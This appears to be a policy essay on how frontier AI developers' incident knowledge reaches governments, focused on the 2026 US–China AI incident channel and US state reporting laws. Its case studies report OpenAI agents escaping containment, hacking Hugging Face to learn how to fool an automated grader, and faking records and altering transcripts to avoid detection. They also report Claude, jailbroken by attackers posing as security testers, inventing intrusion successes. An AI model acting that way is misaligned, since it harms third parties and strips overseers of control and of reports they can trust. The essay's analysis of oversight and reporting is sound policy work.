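# The role of frontier AI developers in crisis communication between states

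## What a crisis channel between states is, and why companies matter to it

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets two or more governments reach each other quickly in an emergency. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war the year before, and both had learned that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly for a crisis involving nuclear weapons. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph runner, and the ambassador could only hope that the man went straight to the Western Union office. The hotline gave the leaders a direct link, which they later used to try to calm crises such as the Six-Day War.

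In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up such a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. Unlike the 1963 hotline, it faces the difficulty that companies will usually hold the facts about an incident. The most capable general-purpose AI models come mostly from companies known as frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or DeepSeek in China. Many of these models run on machines that the developer rents from a cloud provider. If a model causes or threatens serious harm across a border, someone will have to get the facts from these companies to the governments that use the channel.

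### Sharing, reporting and notification

People in the field use several terms, often interchangeably, for passing on such facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several frontier AI developers share safety information, tried to distinguish these terms in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is the routine, two-way exchange of safety knowledge outside any particular incident. A developer might brief a government agency on a worrying new capability, or tell a competitor about a way around a model's safeguards. The exchange depends on trust, because companies hold back when they fear that what they share will lead to a fine or a lawsuit, or help a rival.

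Incident reporting is more formal. A company tells a designated public authority that an event meeting certain criteria has occurred. The report goes one way and follows the event. A law or an agreement usually requires it, although companies can also report voluntarily. If the authority defines reportable events too broadly, serious cases get lost among trivial ones. The Forum also warns against deadlines so tight that a company has to report before it has worked out the cause. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions and longer deadlines. But the point about deadlines is especially important between states, because a crisis channel has to be fast to be useful, and fast first reports are the most likely to be wrong.

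The brief treats incident response, meaning containing an incident and recovering from it, as another separate activity. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, with outside help where needed. So during the hours when two governments would most want to talk, the people who know most about the problem are company employees busy trying to fix it.

The Forum's scheme ends at the authority that receives the report. It has no term for the next step, in which that authority's government warns another government. That step is incident notification. A company *reports* to a public authority, and a government *notifies* another government. A reporting rule can specify what a company must disclose and by when, but notifying a rival state is a political decision, and the government can shorten the message, delay it or not send it.

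The industry's own information-sharing network does not connect the United States and China. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The first six companies to put it into practice were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese.

### The US–China arrangement of 2026

Washington and Beijing already had crisis lines before they began to talk about AI. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, counts two that are publicly known: a hotline between the capitals, set up in 1998, and a telephone link between the two militaries, added in 2008. Their record is mixed. The military link reportedly helped in 2020, when American defence officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack and used the link to reassure their counterparts. But during the spy balloon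 incident of 2023, the Chinese side ignored the tools for crisis communication. Ruhl concedes that nobody can measure well how much hotlines help, because most of the traffic is classified and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one. In 2024 he nonetheless proposed an AI hotline, either as a new line or as an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the old ones.

The governments took up the idea two years later. In May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing, the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI. On 20 September, a few days before Xi's return visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *Can Washington and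 China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Bessent's reasoning that the world's two leading AI powers should be less opaque to each other. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their export controls on advanced chips out of the proposal, and that a day after the meeting Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

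It accepted within the week. A White House fact sheet of 25 September announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two countries would hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

Both governments have made the same public commitment on the channel, although the first of the Chinese government's two texts was softer than the second. In the passage that Lonergan quotes, its readout of the presidents' meeting says that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", should jointly prevent misuse, and must keep AI under human control. A list of outcomes followed on 26 September, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and its seventh item matches the American text almost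 word for word, including the channel. The remaining differences are small. The Chinese list has the next exchange "in" November where the White House has "by" November, and it uses the term "AI", although the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

They committed to little. Neither text defines an incident or mentions companies. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals easier to understand and so reduces the risk of accidental conflict. That seems the right standard for judging it. A channel can help reduce that risk even between governments that distrust each other, provided each has accurate information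 to share when it calls.

It is less clear who would make the call. At first the channel seems to have been little more than an open line between Bessent and He. The day after they met, WMAL's *U.S. and China Open Communication Line Over AI Incidents* (2026) described a line as already open, based on Bessent's remark that the two countries were speaking directly about the dangers of AI. Bessent and He were the senior officials in those talks, although neither government's September announcement names them as the contacts for the line. The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a statement by China's Commerce Ministry on 24 September that a first AI dialogue had already taken place during the latest round of economic and trade consultations. This explains why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange. Meanwhile, the two militaries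 agreed to conclude their own crisis-communication memorandum.

The US government's main technical contact with frontier AI developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. If the line to Beijing stays with the Treasury, CAISI will have to pass information from developers to the Treasury before it can reach Beijing.

In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell also proposed a hotline in October. Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported that he presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits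 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent reported the most definite result in an interview the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin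 without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them in cyberattacks.

None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place and, if it did, who attended. They also don't mention the incident channel or any role for a company in it. The two presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

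### Why the nuclear model does not carry over

When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the two governments owned the weapons they needed to discuss. In 1971 they also agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of planned missile launches. Each could keep that promise because its own forces held the weapons and planned the launches. An American president who wanted to explain an accident to Moscow could order a general to find out what had happened.

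Some AI incidents would follow the same pattern. Ruhl imagines an autonomous American military system that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would know that the system was its own and that nobody had intended its behaviour, and a traditional hotline would be enough to tell the Chinese military so.

In his other, harder scenario, China learns that the leading civilian AI lab of a third country has trained a very advanced system that has begun to behave strangely. It is amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act together.

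The officials on that call would want to know whether the model was acting without instructions or whether a person, perhaps working for a government, was directing it. Working out who or what is behind an incident is called attribution, and here it could decide whether the two governments treat the event as an accident or an attack. The officials would also want to know which data centres the model was running on and whether anyone could still shut it down. The lab could probably answer some of these questions from its own records, and its cloud provider could answer more, but neither is on the call. The lab's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, is also absent, since Ruhl places the lab outside both the United States and China. Without them, even two well-informed superpowers could spend the few minutes they have comparing guesses.

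If the lab were in California, the situation would be easier because one of the two governments would have legal authority over it. But Washington would still have to reach the company, get a reliable answer, and decide how much of it to share with Beijing. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving "its models". Most American models belong to private companies, and the Treasury cannot warn anyone about a failure that a company has not yet noticed or has not disclosed.

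In 2024, Ruhl suggested that an AI incidents agreement could require each country to give notice of major training runs, and noted that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to report such runs to their own government. The United States would therefore have relied on a domestic requirement to keep its promise to other states, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. How much a government knows about a frontier model, and so can pass on to other states, depends largely on its arrangements with the company that built it.

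Governments have other sources of information, including intelligence agencies, and there are good reasons to keep companies off a line meant for heads of state. A chief executive has no authority to speak for a country, and a rival government might interpret a company's call as a disguised official message. Governments' need for a company's knowledge therefore does not by itself determine what role the company should have.

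One question is whom a company should tell when its model endangers people in another country. It could go only through its home government, which would then decide what to tell other states. Or it could also have a direct line, an agreed way to contact a foreign government, or take that government's call, without going through its own. A second question is what role a company should have in a channel that two states have built for themselves. It might only supply facts beforehand, or it might have engineers on call while the officials talk. A third question is who prevails when a developer and its home government disagree, for instance when the developer wants to warn a foreign government and its home government wants it to keep quiet.

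## What developers and cloud providers know before governments do

Private companies control most of the relevant data on AI's capabilities and failures, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute. The researchers fear that this imbalance would hinder the response to a crisis, and they want developers to expand the trusted mechanisms for informing governments.

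Two well-documented incidents can be used to test the claim. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left a test environment at OpenAI and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its model Claude for espionage.

### What each party can see

When people use a frontier AI developer's model through the developer's own service, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can therefore log what the user asked, what the model answered and which tools the model used. It also knows which account sent the request and can close that account.

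The developer sees even more of what happens inside the company. It knows about models it has never released, how they performed in tests, and which safeguards its staff switched off for an experiment. It may also have the model's "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons about its task, which can help show whether a harmful action was an accident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work in July, including this reasoning. The researchers depended on OpenAI for these transcripts.

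A cloud provider knows who rents its machines, how many chips they use, for how long and in which data centre. It can also measure the traffic going in and out. But it usually doesn't examine what a customer is computing, because contracts, privacy rules and sometimes encryption prevent it. It might not be able to tell an ordinary training run from a model out of control, since both can keep many chips busy. Some providers see more, such as Google, which also owns the developer Google DeepMind. When customers use a developer's model through a cloud provider's own service, the provider may hold the logs while the developer sees little.

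In the July incident, the agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal Labs. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was intact, but a provider can have sound systems and still know little about what happens in the space its customers rent.

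A cloud provider can also cut off service without the developer's help. That would matter most if the developer had lost control of its own systems, as OpenAI partly had in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's infrastructure, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's staff could still stop the tests, but if they had been locked out, the owner of the machines might have been the only party able to do so. However, a provider that acts on its own judgment risks shutting down a legitimate service or losing evidence, and it could rarely be sure from chip use and traffic alone that a shutdown was justified.

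The victim of an attack can see what the intruder did. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, but the company could not identify the model that powered them.

A government sees less of any one incident but can look across many. Police receive reports from victims, intelligence agencies watch foreign networks, and officials can compare what several companies tell them. A government may be the only party able to trace an attack to a particular ministry or military unit abroad. But it doesn't have the same view of a private company's test environment, and the published accounts of the July incident don't suggest that any US agency knew whose agents were involved before OpenAI did.

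### Models that anyone can download

A developer loses most of its ability to see how people use a model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy on their own machines, and the developer gets no log of that use. It also cannot cut off a user by closing an account, take the copy back, or restore a safeguard that someone has removed.

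Hugging Face's response to the attack shows how little the developer of a downloadable model can see of its use. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models that ran on their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. None of the attacker's data left the company, which Hugging Face counted as an advantage, but this also meant that Z.ai could not have seen from its own servers that its model was helping to investigate the attack. Z.ai would have been just as unable to see the attacker using GLM-5.2 in the same way.

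Many leading Chinese models are available in this way. In August, senators wrote to the administration that many Chinese systems were inexpensive, widely available and easy to deploy (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If Bessent is right that attackers use Chinese models, the models' developers and Beijing will often know nothing about the attacks.

Chinese developers know how their models performed in tests, and they can monitor the versions they run themselves. Beijing could therefore warn Washington that a new model was unusually good at something dangerous, preferably before its developer published the weights. But Beijing could not promise to report every misuse of a copy that someone else runs in Texas or Brazil. The owner of the machines might be the only one with records, and in Texas that owner would probably be an American company.

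Bessent's idea of each country warning about "its models" is lopsided. The leading American developers keep their strongest models on servers they control and could in principle trace an incident back to an account or a test. For a downloaded Chinese model, there may be no records in China to trace. A promise to warn would cover more incidents if it also applied to the country where a model was running.

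### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a timeline of knowledge

Washington and Beijing had no AI channel in July 2026, and nobody needed one because both companies were American. But the record is unusually full, and it can be used to estimate what the US government could have told another government on each date if the companies had passed on everything they knew. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, so they rest largely on the company's own reconstruction.

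In May, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking skills. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. If OpenAI had reported this, the US government could have told other governments that an American developer was having trouble containing its models, but it could not have named a victim.

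Between 5 and 7 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and added restrictions, and the next day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. A US message sent then would probably have said that an American company had lost control of some agents inside its own network and had fixed the problem. Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July.

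**8 to 13 July.** The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice. Until Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, no government could have learned of the attack from either company.

On 16 July, Hugging Face published its disclosure and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because of the agents' sophistication, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The company had no more than a suspicion, so the US government could truthfully have told other governments only that AI agents had attacked an American company and that nobody knew who was behind them.

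This is the most dangerous point in the sequence for a crisis channel. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using AI agents for attacks, so an American official looking for a culprit would have had reason to suspect China. If that official had asked Beijing for an explanation, the call would have been about a test at a company in San Francisco.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack, which OpenAI's models had carried out, had affected OpenAI's own data. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts the companies' first communication about the hack on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. The two accounts are consistent if those people didn't count a customer's enquiry. Either way, the US government still could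 not have said who was responsible.

On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents active in the company's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. A well-informed US government would have had two separate incidents to describe, one at Hugging Face with no known culprit and one involving OpenAI's agents, which were not known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

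On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies were very probably investigating the same incident. Washington could now have told another government what it would most want to know: that the agents belonged to an American company, that they had apparently acted without orders, and that the company was trying to contain them.

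On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible. It had identified the models only the day before, so a confidential warning to another government could have arrived at most about a day before the announcement.

It is unclear how much the US government knew at this stage. Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. After the announcement, a White House official said that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. But the FBI declined to comment when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, and OpenAI had not replied by 23 July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

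Congress also lacked information. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee were still requesting a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's written reply to his questions named no law enforcement or other government agency with which it had shared information, whether or not the law required it to.

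**23 July to 26 August.** A government that had relayed OpenAI's early findings would have had to keep correcting them. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. They later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. If Beijing had asked on 23 July whether the models were off, Washington could have confidently given the wrong answer. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

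OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI then brought in to study the agents' behaviour, reached a different conclusion in August. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. They also counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which took part in the attack.

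These corrections did not change the finding most relevant to a foreign government, that no person had ordered the attack. But such a government would have had to take the finding largely on trust, because the supporting evidence was in OpenAI's records.

### Anthropic's espionage disclosure

Anthropic detected suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic has not said when the misuse began, so its account doesn't show how long the users worked undetected. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed a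 handful of successful intrusions. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

During the ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It didn't name the authorities or say when it told them. The order of notification is also unclear, because the report's summary lists the affected organisations before the authorities, and its later section on the response reverses them. So the public record doesn't show whether the US government heard before the foreign government agencies on the target list, or whether Anthropic told any foreign government directly.

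The public basis for the attribution is similarly thin. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Its report describes in detail how the group used Claude, and calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, but gives no evidence connecting the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold such evidence, since publishing it could help the group hide. But Beijing routinely denies sponsoring cyberattacks and objects to accusations made without proof. An American official who wanted to press the matter with Beijing would have needed more evidence than the report contained, either from US intelligence or from Anthropic's files.

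Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude, not what the attackers did with other models or by hand. Claude's reports on the operation often contained overstated findings and sometimes invented ones, such as credentials it had supposedly obtained that did not work. A victim count based on its reports of success would therefore have been too high.

Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Such an error does little harm in a blog post, but in an urgent message between governments it could make an espionage operation look like an attack on a far larger scale.

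Such disclosures have since become more common. Anthropic released another report on misuse in September 2026, covering more than thirty groups it tracks, according to an index of the company's publications.

### An accident and an attack call for different messages

OpenAI's models caused the harm at Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had strong reason to tell Beijing quickly that the agents were American and that nobody had sent them. OpenAI would have had to supply the proof, but it also had the most to lose from a full account. The Chinese government might reasonably have suspected that the story of a test gone wrong was cover for an intelligence operation. Transcripts showing what the agents were trying to do would have helped answer that suspicion but would also have revealed a good deal about an unreleased model.

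Anthropic suspected the Chinese government of sponsoring the group, so an early warning to Beijing over a US–China line could have alerted the group that Anthropic had found it. The organisations under attack and the governments of the countries they were in needed the information first. A channel to Beijing might have been useful later, for a protest or a demand to stop, once Washington was confident enough to adopt Anthropic's accusation.

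Governments may have to choose between these two kinds of message before they know which kind of incident they face. On 16 July, the attack on Hugging Face looked to the company like the work of a hostile "agentic attacker". Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable one without restrictions. Only the comparison with OpenAI's records showed that the apparent attack was an accident. Until a developer has checked its own records, the safest message on a crisis channel is a question or a statement of what happened, without naming a culprit.

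### How far companies really hold the facts

Chatham House's claim holds up well if it is about who holds the records. Only OpenAI had the full logs of its agents, and outsiders had little reason to know that the model behind most of the attack existed. Only Anthropic could see which accounts were directing Claude. Even the independent review of the July incident depended on access that OpenAI granted. Casar objected that the reviewers had six days of supervised access and could not examine events after 13 July. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this cutoff excluded the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. The same article described an earlier, apparently undisclosed episode involving a German wiki.

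A developer can have records of an incident without understanding them, though. OpenAI's servers held evidence of the attack while it was happening, but the company didn't recognise the attack until a week after it ended. Reuters reported that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. But Delangue told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he didn't know why frontier labs failed to do it. OpenAI has since promised closer monitoring and clearer rules on who must respond when a model misbehaves. The published list of decisions those rules will cover includes notifying affected parties but doesn't mention notifying governments.

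A developer's records can also be false. Casar cites the outside investigators' finding that some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter transcripts to avoid detection. Claude's invented successes in the espionage campaign had a different cause but also made the logs less reliable. A government that receives a developer's records in a crisis should therefore try to compare them with traces left on machines that belong to others.

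In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Outsiders learned of these cases when the companies chose to announce them.

Companies have the smallest advantage over governments in two situations. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, the developer may have no records of its use. When the attacker is a foreign state, a company can describe what an account did but may need intelligence agencies to establish who gave the orders.

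The trusted mechanisms that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would help most with facts that a company has already recognised. On 16 July, OpenAI could not have told the government that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because it did not yet know. It could have reported that its agents were breaking out of their test environment and had taken over an internal system, which it already knew from 27 June and 5 July. An agency with both that report and Hugging Face's would have had reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents were responsible for the attack, perhaps four days before the two companies worked it out.

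## How a company's report reaches its own government

In June and July 2026, while OpenAI was struggling to contain its agents, no law clearly required it to tell any government. Before a report reaches the officials who deal with other countries, someone at the company has to notice the event and tell their managers, the company's lawyers have to decide whether it is reportable, and an agency has to receive the report, understand it and send it on. In the United States, that agency may well belong to a state such as California, which is not required to share the report.

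### From an alert to a decision

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers how they prepare for emergencies. OpenAI answered that it had formal incident response plans, some specific to AI safety, with thresholds for escalation, designated response leads and staff on call. It also said it could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

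After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the hacking test continue. Lawyers can only assess events that engineers report to them, so an engineer who judges a problem to be routine may also be deciding whether a government hears about it.

The institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. It did find two voluntary promises about dangerous capabilities, neither of which committed the company to reporting accidents. Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its standard level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

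### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, so only California's law applies in 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with shared definitions and core obligations.

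The state laws differ most in their deadlines. The reporting section of California's SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March, allows only 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that the duty applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company should not be able to wait for certainty. Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July, days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

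| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

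In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, which can be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That makes sense for a danger in Oakland or Albany, but if the people at risk are in Shanghai, the developer has to decide for itself which American authority is appropriate, and it may choose one that has no dealings with China.

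Developers and members of the public can submit ordinary reports to California through an online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. The form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to its report later but does not have to. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without saying whether the model was still running or whether anyone had ordered its actions.

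### Why the Hugging Face attack arguably did not count

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It has to fit one of four categories:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises. The laws set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
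3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. Deception is the only remaining category, and all of its conditions must be met.

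In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence is stronger now because outside investigators later found that some agents had faked records and tried to alter transcripts. The condition about testing is also arguably met, since OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had not designed the test to make them deceive anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

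The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack, which caused limited financial harm, far from the mass injury or destruction that the laws are meant to address. One could answer that models able to break out of a test, attack another company and tamper with the evidence have shown several of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Lawyers could defend either reading, and the developer's own lawyers decide first. They may have to decide before anyone has investigated, even though a report is meant to give officials the information they need to make that judgment.

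Even if the attack was reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have been too slow to help. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. An earlier trigger would have made much more difference. If the law had covered the containment failure behind the 27 June alert, the report would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the agents first got into Hugging Face.

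Arnold and Llerena would therefore widen the definition. They want developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. Agencies would have limited powers to adjust the list as they learned which events mattered. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards. This would suit a crisis channel, because a government deciding whether to call another needs to know early that something has happened and can ask for details later.

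State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked the state in August 2026 to go further by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. One industry executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to afford the monitoring. The monitoring would still help companies notice incidents sooner.

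California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November study of how to implement SB 53. In October, legislators had questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, as reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

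### From a state office to Washington

If a developer reports an incident to California that threatens people in China, SB 53 says the Office of Emergency Services or the state's Attorney General "may transmit" the report to the federal government. Neither has to, and there is no deadline. Before sending anything, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. An incident serious enough to interest the Chinese government would probably raise all four concerns, so state officials may hesitate longest over the reports the federal government most needs.

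SB 53 also does not specify who in the federal government should receive a report. An emergency manager in Sacramento might reasonably choose the FBI for a hack, the Department of Homeland Security for a threat to a power grid, or CAISI for a strange model. A second official would then have to recognise the report's diplomatic importance and forward it to the Treasury or the State Department. New York's financial regulator has a similar power to pass reports on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

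Early warnings may be shared even less widely. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries could alert officials to an unreleased model that was hard to control. But the provision that lets California forward incident reports and employees' reports does not mention the summaries, and the state must restrict access to them to people with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits, which they also find in Illinois. They argue that information about unreleased models is the kind most likely to concern national security, and that states often lack the expertise to act on it.

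Politics also complicates the handover. The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A presidential order of December 2025 put states at risk of losing federal broadband money over their AI laws, Government Technology reported. The federal government would thus be relying on state laws it has tried to discourage to get its warnings. Officials on both sides would probably cooperate in an obvious emergency, but they would do so faster if they had agreed beforehand whom to call.

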